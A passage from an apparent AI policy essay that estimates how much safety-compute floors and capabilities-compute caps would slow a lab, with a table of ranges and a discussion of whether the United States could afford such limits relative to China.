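The other main objection is that these rules could make a lab fall behind its competitors. Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of how much each rule would slow a lab's capabilities research if its staff stayed the same. The floors below are shares of research compute and start from Anthropic's 6%. The caps are shares of all compute and start from Dean and Larsen's 66%. The ranges use the other exponents Greenblatt finds plausible.

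| Rule | Capabilities research slows by | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 25% floor for safety | 10% | 7–15% |
| One-third floor for safety | 14% | 10–21% |
| 20% cap on capabilities | 42% | 30–57% |
| 15% cap on capabilities | 49% | 36–65% |

A lab that adopted the 25% floor alone would fall behind by about five weeks a year. That delay matters when labs release models every few months, but a company could probably survive it. Adopting the 15% cap alone would set the lab back about six months a year, so the cap is realistic only if the lab's main rivals accept it too.

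Rivals abroad might not adopt the same minimum. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States can still slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China, which matters more than a few months' lead in research. If both countries now devote the same share of compute to capabilities, the United States could cut its share from 66% to 15% and still have twice as much capabilities compute as China. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies can't. If five American companies each had a fifth of their country's total, the same cut would take each company from 1.8 times China's pooled capabilities compute to 0.4 times.

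Lifland and colleagues reply that an American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This helps most while Chinese labs are behind. Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) expects governments to try some form of pacing soon anyway, and worries that they will adopt a flawed mechanism if nobody has worked out a better one.
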